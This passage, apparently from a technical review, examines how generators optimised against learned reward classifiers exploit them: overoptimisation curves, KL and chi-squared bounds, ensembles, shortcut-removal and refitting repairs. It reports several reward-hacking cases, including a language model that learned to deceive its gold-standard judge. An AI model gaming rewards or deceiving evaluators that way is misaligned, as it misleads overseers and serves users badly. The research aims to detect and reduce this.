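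In the table, the winner's expected quality falls towards the average but never below it, because the error is independent of quality. If the errors depend on the same features as quality, an optimised generator can end up worse than the original. Let x be the variation in a clip's pitch, in arbitrary units. Suppose the classifier has learned that more variation means more emotion, so its score is U = x, while the true quality is V = x − 0.1x². If the training recordings run from x = 0 to x = 2, the two formulas differ by at most 0.4 over that range, and noisy labels could easily hide the difference. As an optimiser increases x, the score keeps rising, but quality peaks at 2.5 when x is 5, returns to zero when x is 10, and is −2.4 when x is 12.

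*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to beat, because Bayes' rule corrects for it. In the normal-distribution example, this means halving the score. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate, because there may be no sign of the change in the ordinary range.

### How far best-of-n moves the generator

Researchers usually compare a best-of-4 selection with a long training run by their KL divergence from the original generator. For best-of-n it has a simple formula. Rank all of a generator's possible clips by score, and let u be a clip's position in this ranking, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. A random clip is equally likely to fall anywhere, so u has density 1. The best of n clips has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which concentrates near 1. The divergence between the two is

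KL = ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 100, the divergence is 4.61 − 0.99 ≈ 3.62 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. For n = 10,000 it is 8.21 nats, so multiplying the number of candidates by 100 slightly more than doubles the divergence.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If a generator has just two equally likely outputs, always choosing the better one gives a divergence of log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, and drawing more candidates cannot raise it further. The bound is nearly exact when every output is improbable. If no output has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. A TTS system that samples hundreds of tokens seldom produces exactly the same clip twice, so its δ should be small. With n = 100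 and δ of one in ten million, the discrepancy is below 0.002 nats.

KL divergence also limits how much quality can improve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give a short proof for normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ. After a shift of K nats, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t, and the best choice of t gives

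gain ≤ σ√(2K).

At a KL divergence of 3.62 nats, the limit on the gain in quality is 2.69σ. Picking the best of 100 outputs by true quality gains 2.51σ, so no method could do much better at the same divergence. The limit grows with the square root of KL divergence, which is why researchers plot quality against that square root.

### Curves measured with a synthetic gold reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how quality changes as optimisation continues. Asking people to judge outputs at every stage would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead, which they call the gold reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses to written instructions, always marking the response it scored higher as better. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels as proxies. They then optimised a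 language model against each proxy and tracked the gold reward.

In each case the gold reward rose and then fell. With d = √KL, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and original language models, the curves that fitted best were

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

R is the change in gold reward from the original model. The constants α and β are fitted separately for each method, so their values differ. α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first for best-of-n, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. The second formula can't hold very close to d = 0, where its slope becomes infinite.

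The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Beyond that point, the language model would do better with no optimisation. For reinforcement learning, the curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

The team chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold reward fell less steeply. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, whatever their size. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller one's.

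Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the gap between proxy and gold reward to regressional Goodhart while gold reward is still rising, and they attribute the later fall in gold reward mainly to extremal Goodhart. The normal-error formula can't produce a fall, so the kind of noise it assumes is not the whole explanation.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, so a KL budget that was safe for one method doesn't carry over to the other. The two methods looked much more alike when the team plotted gold reward against proxy score instead of KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had about the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early, although the team thought this might depend on their training settings.

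The gold reward is an imperfect stand-in for people. It is the same kind of model as the proxies and may share some of their mistakes, in which case the experiment would underestimate the damage. The experiment also cannot detect any mismatch between the gold reward and what people want. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) chose not to train directly on the large reward model that served as the truth in their experiment, because they found that enough optimisation could exploit it too. The 2022 experiments also excluded adversarial Goodhart because the language models were too weak for it, and the team warned that the curves might not hold for more capable models.

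The reinforcement-learning curve also describes methods without a separate reward model, such as the preference training that Shin and colleagues used for their Korean voice. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4's preferences in place of a gold reward, and the curve fitted their results with half the error of a quadratic. Correcting for response length did not remove the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

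### Why a KL penalty may not preserve quality

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when scores are heavy-tailed, a tuned generator can make large gains in score without moving far from the original. A KL penalty may then fail to protect quality, because it only limits that movement.

If scores exceed x with probability 1/x², one output in a trillion scores above a million. If the generator instead produces such outputs once in 100,000 attempts and otherwise behaves as before, the average score rises by about 20, but the KL divergence is less than 0.0002 nats. Raising a normally distributed score by 20 standard deviations would take at least 200 nats. Average quality hardly changes because 99.999% of the outputs are unaffected. In general, the theorem shows that the average score can become arbitrarily large while the divergence shrinks towards zero.

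The theorem assumes that the original generator's scores are heavy-tailed with a finite average. The conclusion that quality stays near its original level also requires quality to be light-tailed. The theorem doesn't require error and quality to be independent. But it proves only that such generators exist, not that training would find one. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that score and divergence would grow together under an ordinary KL penalty.

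They also prove that if error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises quality without limit.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, meet these assumptions. Scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal. Scores for random strings of tokens were also consistent with light tails, though less clearly for the larger model. A search for high-scoring strings found none that would make the strategy above worthwhile. Using the highest-scoring string it found 1% of the time would have added 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raised reward by less than 0.03. However, the search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings, and light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them.

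Many rewards in speech have a fixed maximum, so their upper tails cannot be heavy. An emotion probability never exceeds 1, and the log-probabilities in DiffRO never exceed 0. The heavy-tail theorem therefore doesn't explain the clicks that the emotion reward encouraged. It is more likely to apply to preference models, because their scores usually have no fixed maximum.

The assumption that error is independent of quality is the less realistic one. The two are linked if, for example, a click raises a clip's emotion score and makes the clip worse. Kwa and colleagues think such a link probably explains why the gold reward fell in the 2022 experiments even though open reward models appear light-tailed. The problem can occur even when errors average out to zero. In one of their examples, errors are large for outputs of middling quality and absent for the rest, so nearly all of the very highest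 scores belong to middling outputs.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, which limits how much extra weight the rarest outputs can receive. This keeps the average score bounded for sub-Weibull distributions, a class that includes some heavy-tailed distributions but excludes power laws like the one above. The guarantee covers only the score, so quality could still decline.

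### Defining a proxy by its correlation with quality

Laidlaw and colleagues observe that people choose a proxy because it works on behaviour they have already seen. They therefore define a proxy as a score that has a positive correlation r with true quality under a reference policy, which here means the generator before optimisation. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy results in lower true quality than under the reference policy. Skalse and colleagues had earlier defined a proxy as unhackable only if it was equivalent to the true reward up to scaling, a condition hardly any learned score would meet.

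Under the new definition, they prove that

ΔV/σ_V ≥ (1/r) · [ΔU/σ_U − √((1 − r²)·χ²)].

ΔV and ΔU are the changes in average quality and average score, and σ_V and σ_U are the standard deviations of quality and score under the reference policy π₀. χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the optimised generator π from π₀, which is the average of π(y)/π₀(y) − 1 over outputs y from π. If the score has risen by more than the square-root term, quality must have risen too. This suggests training on the score minus a penalty proportional to √χ².

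The chi-squared divergence grows with the ratio π/π₀, while KL divergence grows only with its logarithm. In the heavy-tailed example, outputs that were one in a trillion become one in 100,000. This change gives a KL divergence of less than 0.0002 but a chi-squared divergence of about 100.

The theorem requires a positive correlation, finite variances (which the 1/x² example lacks), and an optimised generator that produces only outputs the reference could also produce. It does not require independence or normal distributions. Whether a classifier qualifies as a proxy depends on the generator. For example, UTMOS scores were negatively associated with listeners' judgements of human-likeness in customer-service speech, so UTMOS would not count as a proxy for human-likeness in that setting.

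The guarantee is also conservative. In the normal example, r is about 0.71, and best-of-n has a chi-squared divergence of n²/(2n − 1) − 1. The theorem guarantees an improvement for up to 12 candidates. With 100, it guarantees only that quality falls by no more than 3.5 standard deviations, although quality actually rises by 1.77.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared KL and chi-squared penalties in five environments. In one, they trained a language model against a small reward model and used a larger one to measure true reward. True reward was 16.37 before training and fell to 9.16 after training without a penalty. It reached 16.81 with a KL penalty (standard deviation 0.27 over five runs) and 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty (standard deviation 0.07). The chi-squared penalty therefore gave more consistent results, but its typical result was at most slightly better. These figures are for each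 penalty at its best strength, which a developer could identify only with some measurement of true quality.

The other environments, such as controlling a diabetic patient's insulin, involved many successive actions. A small change in each dose could lead to very different glucose levels. Penalising changes in the individual doses did not improve on the reference policy, but penalising changes in the states the patient reached worked better. For a generator that produces a single response, the two approaches are the same.

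### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare best-of-n and related selection methods to an auction in which the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. In one experiment with 60,000 responses, they made the proxy wrong only for the top 5% of scores, where a higher proxy score meant lower quality. With 50 candidates, there is a 92% chance that at least one falls in that top 5%. From about 50 candidates onward, a softer selection rule that sometimes picks a lower-scoring candidate achieved roughly 10% more true reward than always picking the highest-scoring one.

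They also trained small reward models on labels from a larger one, some with a quarter of the labels wrong, and applied them to 12,600 responses for each of 800 prompts. In some runs the true reward rose and then fell as n increased. If a proxy disagreed with the true reward from the start, it was best not to optimise at all.

True quality under best-of-n can rise, fall and rise again as n grows. Suppose a classifier measures normally distributed quality perfectly, except that one clip in a hundred has a buzz that adds 20 points to its score without affecting its quality. The winner's quality reaches about 1.5 with 20 candidates. It falls to about 0.8 with 200, when a buzzing clip usually wins, and returns to about 1.5 with 1,000, because the classifier then picks the best of about ten buzzing clips. Limiting quality to a fixed range would not remove this pattern, so Khalaf and colleagues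 go too far when they state a theorem that any bounded, non-negative measure of quality either keeps moving in one direction or turns exactly once. A single turning point, which would make the best n easy to find, does follow if average quality rises and then falls as the score increases.

Aouad and colleagues asked how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the reward model's training data. In their theory, M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and a developer knows nothing about the quality of any others. The possible gain is therefore at most

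σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further movement can't raise this limit. The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of preference data, which is slow. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 roughly doubles log M.

The theory assumes that the qualities of different responses are independent and normal. Real reward models violate this because they learn patterns that apply to responses they have never seen. The experiments still fit the predicted shape well. A 70-billion-parameter gold reward labelled the comparisons, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters chose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for √M. Log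 M explained 99.0% and did slightly better than √(log M) when labels were noisy, so the results support slow growth more firmly than the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the relationship with human preferences or with a generator trained by reinforcement learning.

A single optimisation budget may also suit some prompts better than others. Ba and colleagues generated 50 images for each of 20 prompts and found that the highest achievable reward varied between prompts. They argue that pushing every prompt towards the same target encourages shortcuts on prompts whose good images can't score that high. They also expect rewards that predict human choices poorly to fail sooner. CLIP agreed with people's choices only 60.3% of the time, and raising its score had lowered predicted preference in their experiments.

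## Which repairs reduce the exploitation of a reward classifier?

A developer can change the classifier, change how the generator is optimised against it, or keep retraining the classifier on the generator's latest outputs. All three have reduced exploitation in experiments, but none has eliminated it. Most of the evidence comes from other automatic scorers, which may share the original classifier's faults, so the few tests with human judges or exact checks deserve more weight.

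### Averaging several classifiers

An ensemble combines the scores of several classifiers, usually by averaging them. This helps when the classifiers make different mistakes. If one classifier in five overrates an off-topic answer, the other four bring the average down.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues built ensembles of reward models for text in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained the language model T5 five times with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same human preferences. The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on held-out examples. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

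The team then used the reward models to choose among candidate summaries of online posts. Summaries chosen by a single reward model beat those of the unoptimised language model 85.3% of the time. Averaging five reward models that shared their pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with different pretraining raised it to 90%. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences judged these comparisons, so it may have shared some of the ensemble members' errors. PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen the preferences, also judged the ensembles better. But its judgements showed more cases where reinforcement learning raised the reward and made the answers worse.

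Some faults survived because every reward model in the ensemble rewarded them. About 8% of the answers in a chat assistant's preference data were in list format, but after reinforcement learning against the ensemble, roughly 50% of the assistant's answers were. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for overall quality. When it was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, which gave the reward models less to penalize.

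Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that adding members to an ensemble removes only their independent errors. As the ensemble grows, the trained generator approaches the one that the members' average bias would produce. They also show that shared errors matter so much because, under a KL penalty with weight λ, the best possible generator multiplies each output's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/λ), where r is the reward.

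Suppose a click adds 1 point to a clip's reward without improving the clip, and λ is 0.1. Optimisation then multiplies the ratio of clips with the click to equally good clips without it by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If only one classifier in an ensemble of five makes this mistake, the average error is 0.2 points and the factor drops to e², or about 7.4, but it stays at about 22,000 if all five make it.

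### Training a reward model to ignore known shortcuts

If a developer knows which error the classifiers share, it is possible to train against it. The PRISM method of Ye and colleagues starts with a list of suspected shortcuts in text. A simple program measures each answer's length and variety of vocabulary, and GPT-4o rates features such as sycophancy from 0 to 10. The reward model then learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers by minimising

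−log σ(Δr − λ₁K) + λ₂ Σⱼ ρⱼ².

Δr is the difference in reward between the two answers, and σ is the logistic function. K measures how similar the answers are on the listed features and is near 1 when they match closely. Because K is subtracted, the difference in reward has to be larger when the answers have similar length and tone, so the model has to base the preference on something else. ρⱼ is the correlation between the reward and feature j across a batch of answers, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two corrections.

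RM-Bench tests reward models on answers with subtle differences in content and style. An ordinary reward model's scores on it correlated strongly with length, while PRISM's had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy. PRISM's average accuracy was 71.0%, just ahead of the next best model at 70.1%. But on the hardest of the benchmark's three levels, its accuracy was 46.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing and behind another model's 53.0%. Removing the overall correlations evidently did not make the model reliable on the most difficult pairs.

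Ye and colleagues also optimised a language model against PRISM, using best-of-8 selection and DPO. The model's answers beat GPT-4's more often than answers produced with three other reward models did, without becoming especially long. These results come from AlpacaEval 2, an automatic benchmark, so they don't show whether people would agree.

The main limitation is that somebody has to name the shortcuts beforehand. RRPO identified the clicks in its emotional speech only when people listened to a trained generator's output. ArtifactReward similarly penalises a kind of fault that had already been noticed in images. Domain-adversarial training needs no list of shortcuts, only labels for where each clip came from, but it brought little or no improvement on unfamiliar speech synthesisers.

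A list of shortcut features can also include qualities that people may want. PRISM's features, for example, include GPT-4o's ratings of creativity and helpfulness. A reward model that learns to ignore them could lose part of the target property along with the shortcut.

### Judges that reason before they score

Some newer judge models write out their reasons before giving a score. In *GSRM*, Shen, Jayashankar and colleagues (2026) built one that rates how natural conversational speech sounds. They collected about 31,000 human ratings of intonation, pacing, expressiveness and overall human-likeness. To create examples of reasoning, they measured the pitch, loudness and duration of each vowel and gave GPT-4o these measurements and the transcript. GPT-4o listed strengths and problems in each utterance, then wrote an explanation that led to the human ratings.

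The team trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to produce the same kind of analysis from the recording alone. When the resulting judge, GSRM, scores a new clip, it generates a description of the vowels rather than measuring them, and that description could be wrong.

On dialogues from a speech system not used in training, GSRM's scores correlated at 0.465 with the average human rating. The best correlation for UTMOSv2 was 0.245. Two predictors that Shen and colleagues trained on their own ratings, without reasoning, reached 0.222 and 0.236. On dialogues like those in the training data, GSRM's advantage over the better of these two predictors was much smaller, at 0.401 against 0.384. Reasoning seems to have helped mainly with the unfamiliar system.

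Shen and colleagues describe GSRM as approaching human consistency, because two halves of the listening panel agreed with a correlation of 0.532. They treat this figure as an upper bound, but it is too low for that purpose. The average of half a panel is noisier than the average of the full panel, which is what GSRM had to predict. If listeners' errors are independent, a perfect predictor of their underlying average would reach about

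√(2 × 0.532 / (1 + 0.532)) ≈ 0.83.

GSRM therefore has much more room for improvement than the comparison suggests.

The team also tested GSRM as a reward, and this test provides stronger evidence than most. They trained a conversational speech model with GRPO on 9,200 spoken prompts. The reward was the average of GSRM's ratings, including one for how simple and conversational the wording was. For each of 50 new prompts, five people compared the model's replies from before and after this training. The majority found the trained model more natural for 82% of prompts and less natural for 12%.

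People therefore heard a real improvement in outputs optimised against GSRM. But the team did not train the same speech model with a conventional quality predictor, so the experiment can't show that reasoning made the reward harder to exploit.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares text judges that write out their reasoning with judges that don't. A large open model, gpt-oss-120b, served as the "gold-standard" judge and scored answers from 0 to 9. Smaller models of both kinds learned to imitate its scores. After this training, the two kinds differed much less in how well they agreed with the gold-standard judge.

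When a language model trained against a judge that did not reason, that judge's scores kept rising while the gold-standard scores began to fall. Training against a reasoning judge produced very high gold-standard scores, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that the language model had learned to deceive the gold-standard judge instead of responding well to users.

The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, the usual judge for the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark. In the benchmark's creative-writing section, the small trained model won about 90% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers had already added instructions to the gold-standard judge's prompt to guard against such answers. Reasoning had prevented the familiar divergence between the two judges' scores, but their agreement hid the exploitation. A listening test like the one for GSRM is valuable partly because it doesn't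 depend on a second model detecting the problem.

### Flattening steep parts of the reward

A developer who cannot improve the classifier can still restrain the optimiser. A KL penalty does this, but it restrains useful and harmful changes alike. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, try to avoid one kind of harmful change using research on adversarial examples.

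Kim and Sim argue that image generators exploit reward models where the reward is steep, just as adversarial examples occur where a classifier's output changes sharply. They measure the steepness, or sharpness, at an image x as

S = r(x) − min r(x + ε),

where r is the reward and the minimum covers all changes ε up to a small size ρ. A large S means that the high reward disappears after a slight alteration.

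During fine-tuning of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator, with the preference model HPS as the reward, the images became sharper while their scores from two other preference models, PickScore and ImageReward, fell. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward. All these quantities change as training continues, so the correlations don't show that sharpness caused the decline. PickScore and ImageReward also only approximate human judgement.

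The repair evaluates the reward at a slightly worse version of each image,

x′ = x − ρ · ∇r / ‖∇r‖,

which moves the image a short distance in the direction that lowers the reward fastest. An image on a narrow peak loses most of its reward, while one in a broad, high region keeps it. The method makes a similar change to the generator's weights before calculating each update. It leaves the reward model as it is, whereas RRPO had to retrain its reward model to make it more robust.

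The repair most improved AlignProp, an existing method for training an image generator with a reward's gradient. Alone, AlignProp raised HPS from 23.57 to 24.93 but lowered PickScore from 20.55 to 20.21. With the repair, HPS rose to 32.02 and PickScore to 21.53. The effect was much smaller in other cases. On the newer Stable Diffusion 3, PickScore was 22.40 before training, 22.37 after training with the ReFL method, and 22.41 after training with ReFL and the repair.

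The repair does more than keep the generator close to its starting point. For ReFL, it reduced the distance between the original and trained generators' images, measured by FID, from 76.4 to 48.7. But for another method, DRTune, the preference scores improved even though the distance rose slightly, from 88.8 to 92.9.

Kim and Sim also asked 17 people to compare images. They regard the results as supporting evidence but acknowledge that the study was too small for firm conclusions.

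Flattening is unlikely to correct an error that extends over a broad range of images. Hong and colleagues saw oversaturated colours after training with HPS. The HPS score may rise gradually with saturation, which would leave no narrow peak for flattening to remove. PickScore and ImageReward might also reward such colours, in which case they would not reveal the problem.

### Refitting a video reward as the generator changes

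A classifier can also fail because optimisation produces outputs unlike anything in its training data. In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with Wan2.1, an open video generator with 1.3 billion parameters. Their reward model scores a video's latents, the compressed representation in which the generator works, before the system turns them into pictures. It shares the generator's network and adds a small scoring component called the head.

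The team first trained the generator against a fixed reward. With no other restraint, the videos blurred by step 15 and collapsed by step 100. Continued training on real videos slowed the damage. The motion and image-quality measures come from VBench, an automatic benchmark for generated video.

| Step | Reward | Motion | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.06 | 67.91 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.17 | 67.07 |
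| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.78 | 64.23 |

The motion figure is the percentage of videos that VBench classifies as moving, so by step 1,000 most of the videos were nearly static. The generated videos had also become more alike and had left the region of the reward model's feature space that real videos occupied. At step 500, the reward model scored generated videos 0.753 on average and real ones 0.554. In a larger sample from a fixed-reward run, only 1.3% of the nearest neighbours of a real or generated video were of the other kind. The reward model had learned nothing about quality in the region that the generated videos occupied.

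The damage was different in another run with a fixed reward, where motion had barely changed by step 500 but image quality had fallen to 60.01. The choice of features also affected how soon motion declined. The motion score fell below 30 after 850 updates when the reward model used the eighth block of the generator's network, and after 290 when it used the sixteenth.

Su and colleagues' repair, CoRE, refits the head throughout training. In each round, the head takes ten training steps on newly generated videos and real ones, and then the generator takes one step against the updated reward. The head minimises

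softplus(ℓ(g) − ℓ(x⁺)) + 0.5 · softplus(ℓ(x⁻) − ℓ(x⁺)),

where ℓ is the score before conversion to a value between 0 and 1, g is a generated video, x⁺ is a good real video and x⁻ is a poor real one. The function softplus(a) = log(1 + eᵃ) is small when a is well below zero, so both terms favour a high score for the good real video.

With only the first term, the head would learn to distinguish real videos from generated ones, perhaps through artefacts that nobody can see, and would score videos on whether they are real instead of whether they are good. The poor real videos prevent this by requiring the head to judge quality among real videos too. However, the loss never compares two generated videos, so how well the head can tell a good one from a bad one still depends on whether what it learned from real videos carries over.

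CoRE restrains the generator in three ways. Its reward loss is

max(0, ℓ(x⁺) − ℓ(g)),

which becomes zero once the generated video scores as high as a good real video for the same prompt. A "kernel anchor" pulls the generated video's features towards those of that real video. Finally, the generator continues its ordinary training on real videos, which also stops the network it shares with the reward model from changing too quickly.

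### How much do CoRE's anchors matter?

Su and colleagues found that refitting the head alone did not prevent a collapse. They tested versions that refitted it but aimed for a fixed high score and had no kernel anchor. The table shows the version with the lower learning rate. The average covers six VBench measures.

| Version | Motion | Image quality | Subject consistency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
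| Starting model | 68.06 | 67.91 | 96.35 | 81.38 |
| Refitting without the anchor, step 300 | 89.67 | 63.75 | 95.59 | 83.60 |
| Refitting without the anchor, step 750 | 19.44 | 62.10 | 97.50 | 73.42 |
| CoRE, step 600 | 86.72 | 64.40 | 92.89 | 84.05 |

At step 750, the version without the anchor produced mostly static videos. Subject consistency rose because an object that doesn't move looks the same in every frame. With a higher learning rate, this collapse happened by step 450.

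In a separate comparison of runs from the same starting point, aiming for a fixed score of 0.9 reduced motion to 56.9. The head's scores stayed near 0.55 for both real and generated videos, so the generator never reached the target and the reward kept pushing it towards higher scores. With the relative target, the reward loss was zero on 44% of the generator's steps, and motion ended at 69.4. Adding the kernel anchor raised motion to between 82 and 85 but lowered image quality from 65.9 to about 61. According to Su and colleagues, the anchor leads the generator to copy the movement in the paired real videos, and probably also their low-resolution appearance.

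These ablations make CoRE's overall gain uncertain. The main CoRE result averaged 84.05 on the six measures, but the comparison's two runs with the kernel anchor averaged 81.0 and 81.4, no better than the starting model. All three runs scored below the starting model's 67.91 on image quality. CoRE's published results also stop at step 600, earlier than the step at which the slower version without the anchor collapsed, so a longer run would better test CoRE's stability.

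CoRE raised the total score across all of VBench's measures from 83.96 to 84.92, slightly above the best competing method's 84.78. VBench relies on learned models, and Su and colleagues also used it to compare designs for the reward model. They did not ask people to rate the videos. The results are good evidence that CoRE avoids an obvious collapse, but they don't show that viewers would prefer its videos.

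### What can refitting teach without new human labels?

CoRE can refit its head without new human ratings because the only label each video needs is whether the generator produced it. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of information to train language models. A judge learns to distinguish reference answers from the generator's current answers, and the generator's reward is the probability the judge gives to its answer being a reference.

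Bou and colleagues tested this on multiplication, arithmetic puzzles written as code, and converting chemical notation into formulas. An exact checker measured the results but did not supply the reward. With a large enough judge and enough training, the generator became as accurate as one trained with the checker as its reward. On the arithmetic puzzles, training with a 32-billion-parameter judge eventually gave better results than training with the checker. Because the checker measured the target property directly, these results are stronger evidence than a rise in another learned score.

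To keep the judge useful, the team paused the judge's training when it became too accurate, because a judge that easily rejects every answer gives the generator little to learn from. In the final experiment, they also included older outputs in the judge's training so that it would still recognize tricks the generator had used before.

Rewarding resemblance to reference answers works well in arithmetic because every reference answer is correct. In the final experiment, the generator wrote grant abstracts from their titles. Scientists found its abstracts harder to distinguish from real ones than abstracts by leading language models. The training aimed for this, but an abstract can look real without describing a good research project.

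New human judgements can supply the missing information about quality, but they cost more. Shin and colleagues, for example, collected rounds of comparisons for their Korean voice.

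## When do a classifier's judgements carry over to generated outputs?

Some classifiers judge generated outputs nearly as well as people do. The emotion recogniser C2SER lost about four points on synthetic versions of IEMOCAP, and in three image benchmarks from 2026 the automatic judges agreed fairly closely with human labels. These cases suggest five conditions under which a judgement is likely to carry over, although each has exceptions. They also show that a judge can be good enough for one use but not for another.

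### Three judges compared with people

Image generators often ignore negation. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tests them on prompts such as "a non-red cup" or a backpack that is not above a parking meter. Like GenEval, it locates objects with a detector and applies simple rules, with separate models for colour, material and depth. An image passes only if every named object is present, so a generator can't satisfy "a non-red cup" by leaving out the cup.

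Three people labelled each of 600 generated images. The automatic evaluator agreed with their majority vote at a Cohen's kappa of 0.720, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A single annotator agreed less with the other two (0.656), but two people form a noisier standard than three, so this doesn't show that the evaluator is more reliable than a person. Of eight vision-language models tested as judges, only Qwen3-VL-32B agreed more with the majority vote (0.743), and it has about 26 times as many parameters as the evaluator.

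Elfatairy and colleagues had set the evaluator's thresholds using 140 of the same 600 images. This seems to have inflated the result only slightly, because agreement on the other 460 images, calculated from their figures, was about 87%, compared with 88.5% on the 140. Changing the thresholds improved agreement more than updating the detector did. On the 140 images, new thresholds with the old detector raised kappa from 0.557 to 0.654, while a newer detector with the old thresholds raised it only to 0.564. Both changes together raised it to 0.732.

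*DefaultShift* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether faster versions of image generators, which produce an image in fewer steps, change details that the prompt leaves open, such as the colour of a car. A small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, labelled the colours. If this model made more mistakes on the faster generators' images, the study could mistake labelling errors for real changes.

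People checked 300 images, and the model's colour labels matched their majority vote for 93.3% of images from the original Stable Diffusion XL, 89.5% from the faster Turbo and 90.7% from another fast version, LCM. Neither drop was statistically significant, but the true drop for Turbo could be as large as 12 points. These figures exclude images without a clear colour label. Counting those as errors lowers overall accuracy from 91.2% to 79.3%.

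For *GenOlympiad*, Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) wrote 801 difficult prompts with checkable requirements, such as 23 dice whose top faces add up to 131. Gemini 2.5 Flash answers the easy questions about each generated image directly. For most of the hard ones, it must first mark the evidence on the image, for example by drawing a box around each die. It then checks the marks and tries again if they are wrong. A short program counts the boxes and adds up the numbers.

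The automatic verdicts matched the majority of three annotators on 95.3% of 365 questions. On 117 questions that needed grounding, agreement was 91.5% when the model marked the evidence and 68.4% when it answered without marking it. The published results contain only passes and failures, so they apparently leave out questions where the model could not mark the evidence.

### Five conditions and their exceptions

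A classifier's judgement is more likely to carry over when:

- the outputs resemble the data it was trained on
- the cue it uses still indicates the target property
- it makes similar errors on all the systems under comparison
- its labels match what users want
- optimisation has not moved the outputs.

UTMOS succeeded early on partly because its training set included clips from most of the speech systems in its first test. But a model may also correctly judge outputs unlike its training data if the property being judged looks the same in them. Qwen2.5-VL-3B could still name colours in images from the faster generators, probably because colours look much the same however many steps a generator takes.

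Judgements can also be wrong when the outputs look familiar. The preference model PickScore had a rank correlation of 0.49 with human scores on NegT2IBench prompts that made one positive statement, but −0.02 on prompts that made one negated statement. Both sets of images came from the same generators and showed the same kinds of object. Five other similarity and preference scores also did worse on the negated prompts.

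The likely reason is that the cue had stopped indicating success. A picture of a red cup matches most of the words in "a non-red cup", so a score for image-text similarity can be high for an image the user ruled out. Vision-language judges had a related weakness. Elfatairy and colleagues asked them whether a bench was "non-wooden" instead of whether it was wooden, and made the same change for other negated statements. Every judge then agreed less with people, with kappa falling by 0.013 to 0.188, although the images and the correct verdicts were the same. GenOlympiad's marks may help because they replace an overall impression of many dice with a count of individual dice.

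A judge can also be right without detecting the property. NegT2IBench passes the statement "the horse is not in front of the bench" if its depth estimate doesn't show which is closer. Such cases make up 55.5% of the negated depth statements that passed. Many of these verdicts may be correct, since two objects can be equally far away, but a poor depth estimate would produce the same verdict.

When a classifier is used to compare systems, it matters most that its errors are similar across them. In simulations by Yin and colleagues, labelling errors that affected all generators equally did little harm to the ranking, which still had a correlation of 0.941 with the correct one when 20% of labels were wrong. Ten extra percentage points of error on the faster generators alone lowered the correlation to 0.824. They also created an apparent change in colours of 0.064 where there was none, which is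 roughly the share of images that would need a different colour for two generators' distributions to match.

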